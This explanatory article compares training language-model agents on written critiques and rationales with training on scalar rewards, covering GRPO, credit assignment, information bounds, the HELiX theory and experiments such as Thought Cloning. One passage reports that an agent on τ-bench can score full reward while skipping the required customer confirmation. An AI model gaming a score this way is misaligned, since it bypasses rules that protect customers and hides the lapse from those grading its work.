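# Training AI agents on written reasons versus scalar rewards

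## Background: scalar rewards and written justifications

An AI agent is a system that completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching a database, calling a software tool or writing to a customer. Most current agents run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers improve an agent by training it on feedback about its attempts. In reinforcement learning, that feedback is usually a scalar reward, a single number for the whole attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. An alternative is a justification, a text in which a person or a model explains why an action was right or wrong. Teachers and driving instructors rely mostly on justifications, and chatbot users already write many of them. Scalar rewards remain the standard, partly because a program can often compute them without anyone reading the attempt.

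### A booking that goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a refundable ticket from Boston to Seattle. The agent looks up the customer's profile (step 1) and searches for flights (step 2). It picks the cheapest fare, which is non-refundable (step 3). It tells the customer the times and the price but not the fare conditions, and the customer agrees (step 4). Then it books the ticket (step 5) and sends a polite confirmation (step 6).

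The score is 0. A critic with the transcript could write something more useful: "At step 3 the agent took the cheapest fare without checking the refund terms, although the customer had asked for a refundable ticket."

One complete attempt of this kind is called a rollout. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Training changes the policy so that the agent gives the next customer the right ticket.

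The booking is invented, but it resembles a standard test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 300 flights between 20 US cities. The agent has a written rulebook and tools for reading and changing reservations, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the reservations database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained every required fact. The reward is the product of the two checks, so it is either 1 or 0. An agent that handles five steps well but picks the wrong fare gets 0, the same as an agent that never answers.

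An agent can also break the rules and still score 1. Yao and colleagues point out that it might make the right change without asking the customer to confirm it, which leaves the database correct. The airline rulebook in the successor test, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the agent to list the details of any booking and get an explicit yes before making it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline task, has a language model judge whether the agent followed the rulebook and records the verdict, but doesn't count it in the final score. The score therefore leaves out information about successes as well as failures, and an agent trained on it has no reason to ask for confirmation unless asking helps with the booking.

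### Two ways to change a policy

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts. For the booking, a developer would supply a transcript in which an agent filters for refundable fares, and training would raise the probability of every token the agent wrote in it. This works only if someone can produce such a transcript.

Reinforcement learning starts from the agent's own attempts. The most common family of methods, policy gradients, makes an action more likely if things went well after it and less likely if they went badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the common core of these methods in one line:

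$$\text{change in } w \;\propto\; \Psi_t \cdot \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $s_t$ is everything the agent can see at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it took next. The policy gave that action probability $\pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the gradient of the log probability is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. $\Psi_t$ measures how well things turned out. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude gives a larger update.

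*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the policy gradient as supervised learning on the model's own actions, weighted by how good they turned out to be. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses the same gradient expression for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, with a coefficient that is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning. A scalar reward can enter this expression only through the coefficient, $\Psi_t$, but a critique is text, so a developer can also train the model to write it.

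Using the raw reward as $\Psi_t$ works poorly. With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed attempt has a coefficient of zero and so has no effect, and the updates are noisy because they depend on a few random attempts. Researchers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. Failed attempts then get negative coefficients, and the noise shrinks without changing the average direction of the update. The difference between an attempt's reward and the baseline estimates what researchers call the attempt's advantage.

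### GRPO on four attempts

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the mean reward across several attempts at the same task as its baseline. Suppose the agent tries the refundable booking four times and succeeds only in the attempt where it checks the fare conditions. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the baseline is 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

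The original GRPO also divides these values by the group's standard deviation, which would turn them into about 1.73 and −0.58. Some later versions drop this division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that dividing gives extra weight to tasks on which almost every attempt has the same result, though those may include the hard tasks where a single lucky success is most useful.

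Every token of an attempt then gets the same value. In each failed booking, the value of −0.25 applies equally to the choice of fare at step 3 and to the profile lookup at step 1, which was fine.

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $N$ independent attempts, the chance of such a group is $p^N + (1-p)^N$. With a 10% success rate and four attempts, this is 66%. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, which lowers the chance to about 0.1%. But on a task that the agent solves once in a hundred tries, all 64 attempts still fail about half the time. The agent has the most to learn on such tasks, and a critic could still write a page about each of the 64 failures.

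### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result. GRPO has no explicit solution to it, but can still learn which actions matter by comparing attempts. Suppose all four attempts are equally long and begin with the same profile lookup and the same search. The pushes on each of these shared steps are +0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which sum to zero. At step 3, the pushes on the cheapest fare sum to −0.75, and the refundable fare gets +0.75. The comparison therefore singles out step 3, even though the reward doesn't specify which step mattered.

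In a real attempt, the successful agent might also run the same search twice. The redundant search would then get +0.75 too, and only further groups of attempts could correct for that. The problem grows with the length of the attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that agent attempts run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one reported set-up for fixing software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt of that length fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the wrong call.

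Researchers have many ways to divide the reward more finely, and Zhang counts 56 methods designed mainly for this. One option is to train a second network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Another is process supervision, in which a model scores every step. These methods help locate the problem, but a low score on step 3 of the booking still doesn't specify what to change. An agent could respond by choosing the most expensive fare or a different flight.

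A correct critique can show both where an attempt went wrong and why. Zhang proves that when something outside the transcript affects the outcome, the transcript and the result may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. A critic who sees only the transcript is inferring causes, however confident the critique sounds. One partial remedy is to give the critic privileged information, meaning information available in training but not when the agent is in use, such as the reference solution.

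### Rationales, critiques and reasoning traces

Three sorts of text appear in this research, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| | Who writes it | When | At test time | In the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | A person, a stronger model or the agent | Alongside an action, as the reason for it | Present only if the agent writes its own | "I choose this fare because the customer needs a refundable ticket." |
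| Critique | Usually a person, another model or an error-reporting program | After an attempt or a step | Usually absent | "At step 3 the agent did not check the refund terms." |
| Reasoning trace | The agent | Before it acts or answers | Present, and new each time | "There are four flights. The 9:40 is cheapest. Does she need a bag?" |

A reasoning trace is the agent's working, which may include digressions or ideas that the agent later drops. A rationale only gives the reason for a particular action. Rationales and critiques are both justifications, while a reasoning trace may or may not contain a justification.

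*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real experiment similar to the flight example. It trained agents on the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, where the grader also returns only 1 or 0. A language model critic, which could see the reference actions and scoring criteria, reviewed each attempt step by step. For each mistake that affected the outcome, it wrote one sentence explaining what was wrong, then gave the correct action. It was told to ignore the agent's private reasoning and judge only the visible message or tool call. The agent then trained on the critiques of its own mistakes. At test time there was no critic and no warning that a step had gone wrong, so any benefit had to come from changes in the weights.

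That condition is stricter than it may seem. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, make it part of their problem definition, in which feedback is available during training but not in use. They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on short conversations in which a model answers, reads a critique and answers again. The model learned to use the critiques, so its second answers improved, but its first answers barely did. The first answer is what a user gets when nobody is there to write a critique.

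Other systems keep the critic available at test time. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) trains a small critic to give written advice while an agent works, and rewards the critic when the agent succeeds. The agent's weights never change. The critic raised success rates for four different agent models, three of which were not used in its training. This is a good result for the agent and critic together, but it isn't evidence that an agent has learned anything from the advice. Availability also varies with the type of feedback, and Song and colleagues note that the output of running a program is often still available at test time, whereas human comments mostly are not.

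### How much of the language survives training

Methods also differ in how much of a justification reaches the agent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by whether language takes effect when someone defines the task, while the agent works, or during training. It then orders the training methods by how far each one compresses the language. Here is that order applied to the booking, from least compression to most.

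1. **Whole critiques.** The training example holds the customer's request, the full critique of the failed attempt and a corrected booking. The model can learn how the comment about refund terms leads to the correction.
2. **Filtered text.** The judgement decides only which attempts go into the fine-tuning data. The failed booking drops out, along with the reason for dropping it, and the agent trains on the successful transcript.
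3. **Step scores.** The critic's opinion of each step becomes a number. Step 3 gets a low one.
4. **One preference.** The critic compares two bookings and only the verdict remains, which a reward model (a model that predicts such verdicts) can turn into a scalar.

This scale excludes lessons that an agent stores as notes and rereads before its next task, because they don't change any weights. Tayal and colleagues group these lessons with methods that act while the agent works. The scale also excludes the 0 or 1 from a database check, because that result isn't compressed from language.

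The evidence does not support ranking these forms of feedback from best to worst. Step scores discard the critic's words, but in the studies that Tayal and colleagues review, they clearly beat a single outcome score because they locate the error. A model trained on whole critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Tayal and colleagues concede that no theory yet predicts when verbal feedback improves a policy or reduces the number of attempts needed.

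Discarding written feedback can hurt performance. In one test in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), a method that revises its answers using written feedback won a game of twenty questions 73% of the time. When the feedback was reduced to a binary signal, it won 19% of the time. That drop may overstate the value of written feedback, because a player that ignores feedback and guesses at random wins 41% of the time. Part of the gap comes from giving a method built for text a signal it wasn't designed to use. A fairer comparison would be with a method designed for numerical rewards, such as GRPO.

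### What "better" means, and better than what

The question is whether training on written reasons produces a better agent than training on the same tasks without them. The agent could be better in at least three ways. It might need fewer attempts to reach a given success rate, reach a higher final success rate, or behave better in situations unlike its training, such as by checking the conditions of a hotel booking after learning about refundable flights.

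A single method can do better on some of these meanings than on others. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes after reading feedback on its attempt. The feedback might report a division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused it. On a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy against 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. SDPO therefore appears to do better than GRPO on the first two meanings.

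Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) then noticed, in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, that the original evaluation reused the training problems, with some test cases held back. They split the problems into separate training and test sets and trained for longer. With Qwen3-8B, an open model that both teams used, SDPO again improved faster at first, but GRPO overtook it on the training problems after about 160 steps. On the test problems, GRPO gained 3.7 points over 200 steps, while SDPO lost 2.5.

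The choice of baseline matters just as much. Two natural baselines are reinforcement learning on the scalar reward, such as GRPO, and imitation of actions without reasons, where the agent sees what it should have done but not why. A critic often has information that the score doesn't contain, especially if it has read the reference solution, so a method that trains on the critic's explanations may beat GRPO mainly because of that extra information. Comparing against corrected actions from the same critic controls for this.

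Zeng and colleagues compared training on corrected actions alone with training on critiques and corrected actions together, using the same attempts and the same critic's annotations for both. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small model from Nvidia, solved 47.8% of the airline and retail tasks before training, 52.1% after training on corrected actions alone, and 60.3% after training on both. The combined training raised the score by 12.5 points, 8.2 more than corrected actions alone.

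Imitation can also be such a weak baseline that almost any method looks good in comparison. When Zeng and colleagues trained three small models to copy whole transcripts from a stronger model in a simulated online shop, their success rates fell from 24–43% to 15–19%. The models had picked up the expert's habit of searching and kept searching instead of buying.

Zeng and colleagues tested critique training as a starting point for scalar reinforcement learning rather than comparing the two directly. They ran GRPO on Nemotron from three different starting points, and the run that began from the critique-trained model finished about 5 points ahead of the other two on held-out tasks. It needed about 60 steps to match the best result that GRPO reached in 300 steps from the untrained model. The experiment compares training on reasons and then rewards with training on rewards alone, on one model,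 and the step count excludes the work of collecting and annotating the critiques.

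## How much more a sentence can tell a learner than a score

One way to compare a score with a critique is to count bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries this many bits on average:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This quantity, the entropy of the result, is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, about 0.47 bits at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.08 bits at $p = 0.01$. If the agent solves a task once in a hundred tries, 64 attempts therefore yield at most about 5 bits, mostly from the chance of a success.

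A correct answer, by contrast, carries more information the less the agent expected it. If the agent gives the right answer a probability of $p$, seeing that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, or 6.6 bits at $p = 0.01$. The essay *bits per sample* plots the information in a score alongside the information in a correct answer. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same computing power, as the essay assumes, scores are about as informative as correct answers only in a narrow band near the end of training. This would explain why reinforcement learning often needs tasks that get harder as the agent improves, while ordinary pretraining gains little from such an ordering.

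### One bit per attempt

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) applied this kind of counting to language models. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the example text provides information, while in policy gradient training, a whole attempt provides roughly one bit, regardless of its length.

The argument starts from the update rule, in which a direction is multiplied by an advantage. The direction depends only on the model and on what it happened to write, so it reveals nothing new about what the grader wants. Only the advantage does that. If $G$ is the update, $R$ the unknown reward function and $I$ the number of bits that one reveals about the other, then

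$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

where $H$ is entropy. With a pass/fail reward, the right-hand side is around one bit or less.

In one of Thinking Machines' mathematics runs, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. That comes to at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. So little information should fit into very few weights. The company tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights (an adapter). Even the smallest adapter, with about 3 million trainable weights on an 8-billion-parameter model, matched reinforcement learning on all the weights. The result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since a small adapter might be enough for other reasons. The limit may also apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that learned to predict the environment's replies, such as the airline's search results,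 could learn far more from the same attempt.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information training leaves in the weights. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples, but the extra information did not make the model better at addition. They also planted two-digit secrets in some of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret bits and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so almost never got a reward for one. Similarly, a critic can tell an agent about an airline's unusual refund rule, while a score can only confirm the rule after the agent has found it by chance.

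Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) tests denser feedback. A student model attempts a problem, and a stronger teacher model scores every token it writes. When the student gets an arithmetic question wrong, a reward can mark the answer wrong, but the teacher's scores can also show whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. The company first trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning had taken, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing power.

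Those savings don't count the first run, which had to discover the strategy that the teacher passed on. The teacher's feedback was also numerical, with one number per token, so the experiment provides good evidence for detailed feedback but little evidence about written feedback.

### Turning a critique into a score

Suppose a judge reads a critique of the refundable booking and turns it into a score from 1 to 10. Let $T$ be what the agent should have done, $C$ the critique and $S$ the score. If the judge uses nothing but the critique, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

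$$I(T; S) \le I(T; C)$$

A score derived from a written critique can't contain any information about the task that the critique lacks, and it usually contains less. For example, "it ignored the refund terms" and "it booked the wrong day" might both become a 3. A ten-point score can carry at most 3.3 bits.

The inequality fails if the judge has another source of information, such as a check of the reservations database. It also concerns only what the text contains, so a learner that can't use the critique may still do better with the score.

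### Guessing a ten-digit code

A lock with a code of ten binary digits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, each failed guess rules out one code, and the search can take 1,024 guesses.

Now suppose the lock has a code of ten binary digits and shows the first wrong digit after each failed guess. If that digit is the fourth, the first three are right and the fourth must flip, which leaves 64 of the 1,024 possible codes. Each failed guess settles at least one more digit, so the learner needs at most eleven guesses, and six on average.

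| Feedback after each guess | Information from the first guess | Guesses that always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.01 bits | 1,024 |
| Position of the first wrong digit | 2.0 bits | 11 |
| Number of correct digits | 2.7 bits | 11 |
| The code itself | 10 bits | 2 |

The third row uses a scalar score and does just as well as the second. The guesser starts with all zeros, flips one digit at a time and keeps each flip that raises the count. After nine flips, the count also determines the tenth digit. The first row is so slow because its score has only two values and one of them almost never occurs.

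*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves a similar result for training a policy, which can't reason its way through a list of codes. The paper models a solution as a path through a tree with $H$ layers. If only a fully correct path earns a reward, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$. Adding a numerical bonus at the end of the correct opening steps reduces that growth to roughly $H \log H$.

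Scores can be detailed too, but sentences have the practical advantage that nobody has to design a scale beforehand. Whoever designs a partial score for bookings must anticipate the ways a booking can go wrong, whereas a critic can describe a mistake that nobody had thought of.

### A theory of learning from language feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, turned this kind of example into a general theory. In each round, the agent chooses an action and reads feedback, but never sees the reward the action earns. Researchers judge the agent by its regret, the total reward it lost by not always choosing the best action.

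The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a text that describes the problem fully enough to fix both the rewards and the feedback. For the lock, a hypothesis is a possible code. The theory makes three assumptions:

1. Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of any action.
2. The agent has a verifier, which gives a loss of 0 if a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback on an action, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't.
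3. The feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest possible average loss, even if some individual messages are misleading.

The second assumption depends on the agent's ability to read. After "the first wrong digit is the fourth", the verifier must reject the 960 codes that don't fit, whereas an agent that understood only "wrong" would reject just one.

The difficulty of a problem then depends on how long feedback can leave the agent in doubt about rewards. Take an action $a$ and some earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Xu and colleagues define $a$ as $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on the earlier actions if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$,

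$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2 \;\Rightarrow\; |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the verifier's loss, $r_\eta$ is the reward under hypothesis $\eta$, and $O$ is feedback such as $\eta'$ would produce. The term $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}$ is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. The condition is that if $\eta$ fits the feedback from the earlier actions nearly as well as possible, $\eta$ and $\eta'$ must also nearly agree about the reward for $a$. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action fails this condition, for some tolerance of at least $\epsilon$. This is roughly the number of times the agent can still be surprised.

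For a solution with $L$ steps and $|\mathcal{S}|$ options at each step, the dimension grows as follows. The formulas ignore constant factors, and the last column applies them to a lock with ten decimal digits.

| Feedback | Transfer eluder dimension | Decimal lock |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $O(\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L)$ | 10 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | $O(\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L)$ | 100 |
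| Correction of the first wrong step | $O(L)$ | 10 |
| All the correct steps | $O(1)$ | 1 |

The exponential gain comes from moving from the first row to the second. In the binary lock, pointing out the wrong digit also reveals the right one, but with decimal digits nine alternatives remain, so a correction gives the learner more information.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, language feedback is never harder to learn from than reward, provided the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses this theory to argue that a model learns more efficiently from its critiques than from a reward of 0 or 1. That argument also assumes the critiques are unbiased, which is a strong assumption when the critic is a language model.

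HELiX, the algorithm that comes with the theory, keeps every hypothesis whose average loss is close to the lowest. If one action is optimal under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis under which the highest reward is possible and acts as if it were true. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring logarithmic terms and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

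In the practical version of HELiX, a language model writes several lines of thought as hypotheses, proposes an action for each and scores every action under every hypothesis. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX collected more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than a baseline that wrote a single line of thought and acted on it. Both agents read the same feedback, so the experiment compares ways of using text rather than text with scores. HELiX also doesn't update the model's weights, and the theory doesn't show that a model trained on critiques would learn at the same rate.

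The dimension can also overstate how hard a problem is. It can be infinite when the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards, even though HELiX solves the problem in one step.

### Whether a number can express any goal

An older debate is about whether a scalar can even express what an agent should do. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues, went further and proposed that maximizing reward could account for intelligence in general.

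Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that most real tasks have several conflicting objectives, and that combining them in a weighted sum makes some good compromises unreachable. Suppose three booking agents score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 for speed and accuracy. If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided agents always gets at least 5 and the balanced agent gets 4, so a developer who wants the balanced agent can't get it by adjusting the weights. A scalar equal to the lower of the two scores would favor the balanced agent, so this example counts against weighted sums more than against scalars. But Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, where no gain in speed makes up for any loss of accuracy. In general, no single number can represent such priorities.

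Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- **Completeness:** the goal ranks any two options or treats them as equally good.
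- **Transitivity:** the ranking has no cycles.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives mixing each of them with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

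Ordinary business goals can break these axioms. Suppose an airline wants the cheapest agent whose average complaint rate stays under 1%. It chooses agent A, at 0.5%, over the cheaper agent B, at 1.5%. Now suppose a third agent, which gets no complaints, handles half the traffic. Pairing it with B gives an acceptable average of 0.75% and costs less than pairing it with A, so the airline now prefers B, which violates independence.

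Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, take such cases as a refutation, citing tasks with multiple objectives, aversion to risk or conditions on what the agent could do. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is milder and treats the axioms as a limitation of using a reward, since they exclude goals with incomparable values. One of the restrictions matters less for language agents. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, and a program that grades a finished conversation already has access to all of it.

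Whether a number can express a goal is a separate question from how well an agent can learn the goal from it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current situation, and it leaves open how rewards affect learning. In the lock example, a "right or wrong" reward expresses the goal perfectly but is very hard to learn from, while the number of correct digits is highest at the same code and leads the learner there in 11 guesses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that a ranking of policies does not by itself determine a reward function, so a developer can often choose one that is easier to learn from. Neither proving nor refuting the reward hypothesis would therefore settle whether written feedback produces better agents.

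### Fewer bits, better aimed

Counting bits also overstates how useful text is. If the lock displayed a message about the weather on the day its owner chose the code, the message would contain plenty of information, but none that would help the agent open the lock. Text is useful only if it is relevant to the agent's decision and the agent can interpret it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that rewards have an underrated advantage: across many attempts, whatever matters for success correlates with the reward, and the rest averages out. A worked solution doesn't mark which parts matter, so a model trained to copy it must treat every token as equally important. They tested the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model with only 13 adjustable numbers. On grade-school math problems, training on rewards with GRPO raised its accuracy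 from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 83%.

This is an extreme restriction, and supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. The supervised texts were also solutions without commentary, whereas a critique that singles out the refund terms shows the learner which part matters. The result is therefore weaker evidence against critiques than against imitation.

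Detailed feedback can still penalize correct work. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) trained student models on only two tokens per attempt, few enough for people to inspect. Only a small fraction of the tokens that the teacher penalized most heavily were real mathematical errors. Most were correct, but the teacher would have written something else.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) applies the same explanation more broadly. Reinforcement learning often improves a language model within a few dozen steps, and it does better than repeated fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning has a target at every token. On this view, the few bits in a reward are valuable because they all concern success at the task. They are enough only when the model is already close to succeeding, which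 is why reinforcement learning struggles to teach anything from scratch. The essay is openly speculative and reports no new measurements. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) similarly propose using sparse rewards for a model that can discover better behavior, then dense supervision to compress that behavior into a model.

Unlike a critique, the basic policy gradient update is also guaranteed to point, on average over enough attempts, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, however noisy each attempt is. The guarantee covers only the reward as the developer wrote it, not rules that the score leaves out, such as asking for confirmation.

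A critic can be wrong about the task. Suppose the critic for the binary lock names the wrong position 10% of the time. A learner that starts from all zeros and believes every message will rule out the true code in about 40% of cases. HELiX can tolerate occasional mistakes because it drops a hypothesis only when its average loss is well above the lowest. But if the critic makes the same mistake every time, a false code may fit the messages better than the true one. A learner told only whether each guess opened the lock would still open it within 1,024 guesses.

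## Training agents to state the reasons for their actions

The most direct way to train an agent on written reasons is to give it examples that include both an action and a rationale, and train it to produce both. Researchers first tried this on small agents without language ability, and later on language models. The method greatly improved agents in some experiments and made them worse in others, depending mostly on where the rationales came from and how the training used them.

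### Predicting explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents from scratch to find the odd one out among four objects in a room. The objects varied in color, texture, position and either shape or size. One object was unique in one respect, such as being the only green one, and the agent earned a reward for choosing it. The other features came in pairs, so the agent had to see all four objects to identify the odd one out.

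During training, a program generated two kinds of explanation. When the agent faced an object, the program named the object's features. After the agent chose, the program stated which features made the choice right or wrong. The agent didn't read these sentences but learned to predict them, using a small extra network attached to its memory. The training loss became

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

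Here $L_{\text{explanation}}$ is high when the agent assigns low probability to the words of the true explanation, and $\lambda$ was 0.033 in the main experiments. The predicted explanation did not directly influence the action. Learning to predict explanations could help only by changing the parts of the network that both tasks shared, so the agent needed no explanations at test time.

| Task | Correct choices, reward only | Correct choices, reward and explanations |
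|---|---|---|
| 2D room | 62% | 91% |
| 3D room | 30% | 93% |
| Experiments, easy | 24% | 97% |
| Experiments, hard | 25% | 91% |

Choosing at random would give 25%, so agents trained with only the reward learned almost nothing in three of the four tasks. In the two experiment tasks, only one feature mattered in each episode, and the agent had three trials to find out which. In each trial, it changed objects with a "magic wand" and then chose one. A final trial was worth ten times as much.

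Without explanations, agents relied on the easiest features. In the 2D room, they learned to use position and, to some extent, color, but not shape or texture. When the researchers restricted the task to position and color, explanations gave no advantage.

Any extra prediction task might help a network learn, so Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms did not help. With explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing, the agent learned more slowly in the 2D room and did not learn the experiment tasks at all. Training the agent to reconstruct the image it saw, which provides far more information at every step, wasn't enough either. Supplying the explanations as input didn't help, and it interfered with learning to predict them, presumably because the agent could copy them.

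These controls support the argument that a few relevant bits can be more useful than many irrelevant ones. The explanations identified the features that mattered, which the reward never did. The controls don't show that the bits have to be in sentences, and Lampinen and colleagues expect that predicting the same facts in another format would probably work too.

### Several rules that earn the same reward

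In another experiment, the agent could not have learned from the reward which rule to follow. During training, the odd one out was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn full rewards by attending to any of the three. At test time, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

Agents trained only on the reward chose the object with the unique color 55% of the time, the unique shape 24% and the unique texture 15%. Other agents earned the same rewards but also learned to predict explanations that mentioned a single feature. They chose by the feature in their explanations 96% of the time for color, 88% for shape and 86% for texture.

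When several rules lead to the same action, more attempts with the same reward can't show which rule the agent should follow. Suppose an airline agent is rewarded for buying refundable tickets, and the refundable fare in its training tasks is always the most expensive one. An agent that simply buys the most expensive ticket will score 1 every time, just like an agent that checks the refund terms. Only a rationale that mentions those terms distinguishes the two habits. Demonstrations of good conduct can also fit more than one rule, which is one argument for including ethical reasons in them.

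These agents had to learn what "texture" meant from many similar sentences while also learning the task. A language model has already learned what "refundable" means, so it might need far fewer explanations.

### Copying a demonstrator's thoughts

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) made the agent's action depend on its stated reason. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world of nine rooms where the agent sees only the 7×7 block of squares in front of it. A typical mission was to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key.

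The agent has two modules. The thought generator reads the mission, what the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts, then writes a short sentence such as "open red door to explore". The action generator reads the mission, the observations and the current thought, then chooses a move. Training minimizes the sum, over all steps $t$, of

$$-\alpha \log \pi_{\text{thought}}(th_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{action}}(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_t)$$

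where $m$ is the mission, $o$ the observations, $th$ the demonstrator's thoughts and $a$ its actions. The weight $\alpha$ was 2. Both terms reward imitation and there is no score for completing the mission, so the natural baseline is imitation of the actions alone, not reinforcement learning.

A hand-coded solver produced the demonstrations, and a set of rules translated the solver's internal plans into sentences. The researchers also checked whether extra data or a larger network could explain the gain.

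| Training | Parameters | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 21 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Actions only, more data | 21 million | 2 million | 91.4% |
| Actions only, larger network and more data | 84 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Both modules, but no thoughts to imitate | 83 million | 1 million | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 83 million | 1 million with thoughts | 96.2% |

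Thought Cloning cut the failure rate from 8.8% to 3.8%, and its lead grew on missions that were longer or more complex than those in training. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions, so its remaining weakness was in deciding what to do rather than in carrying it out.

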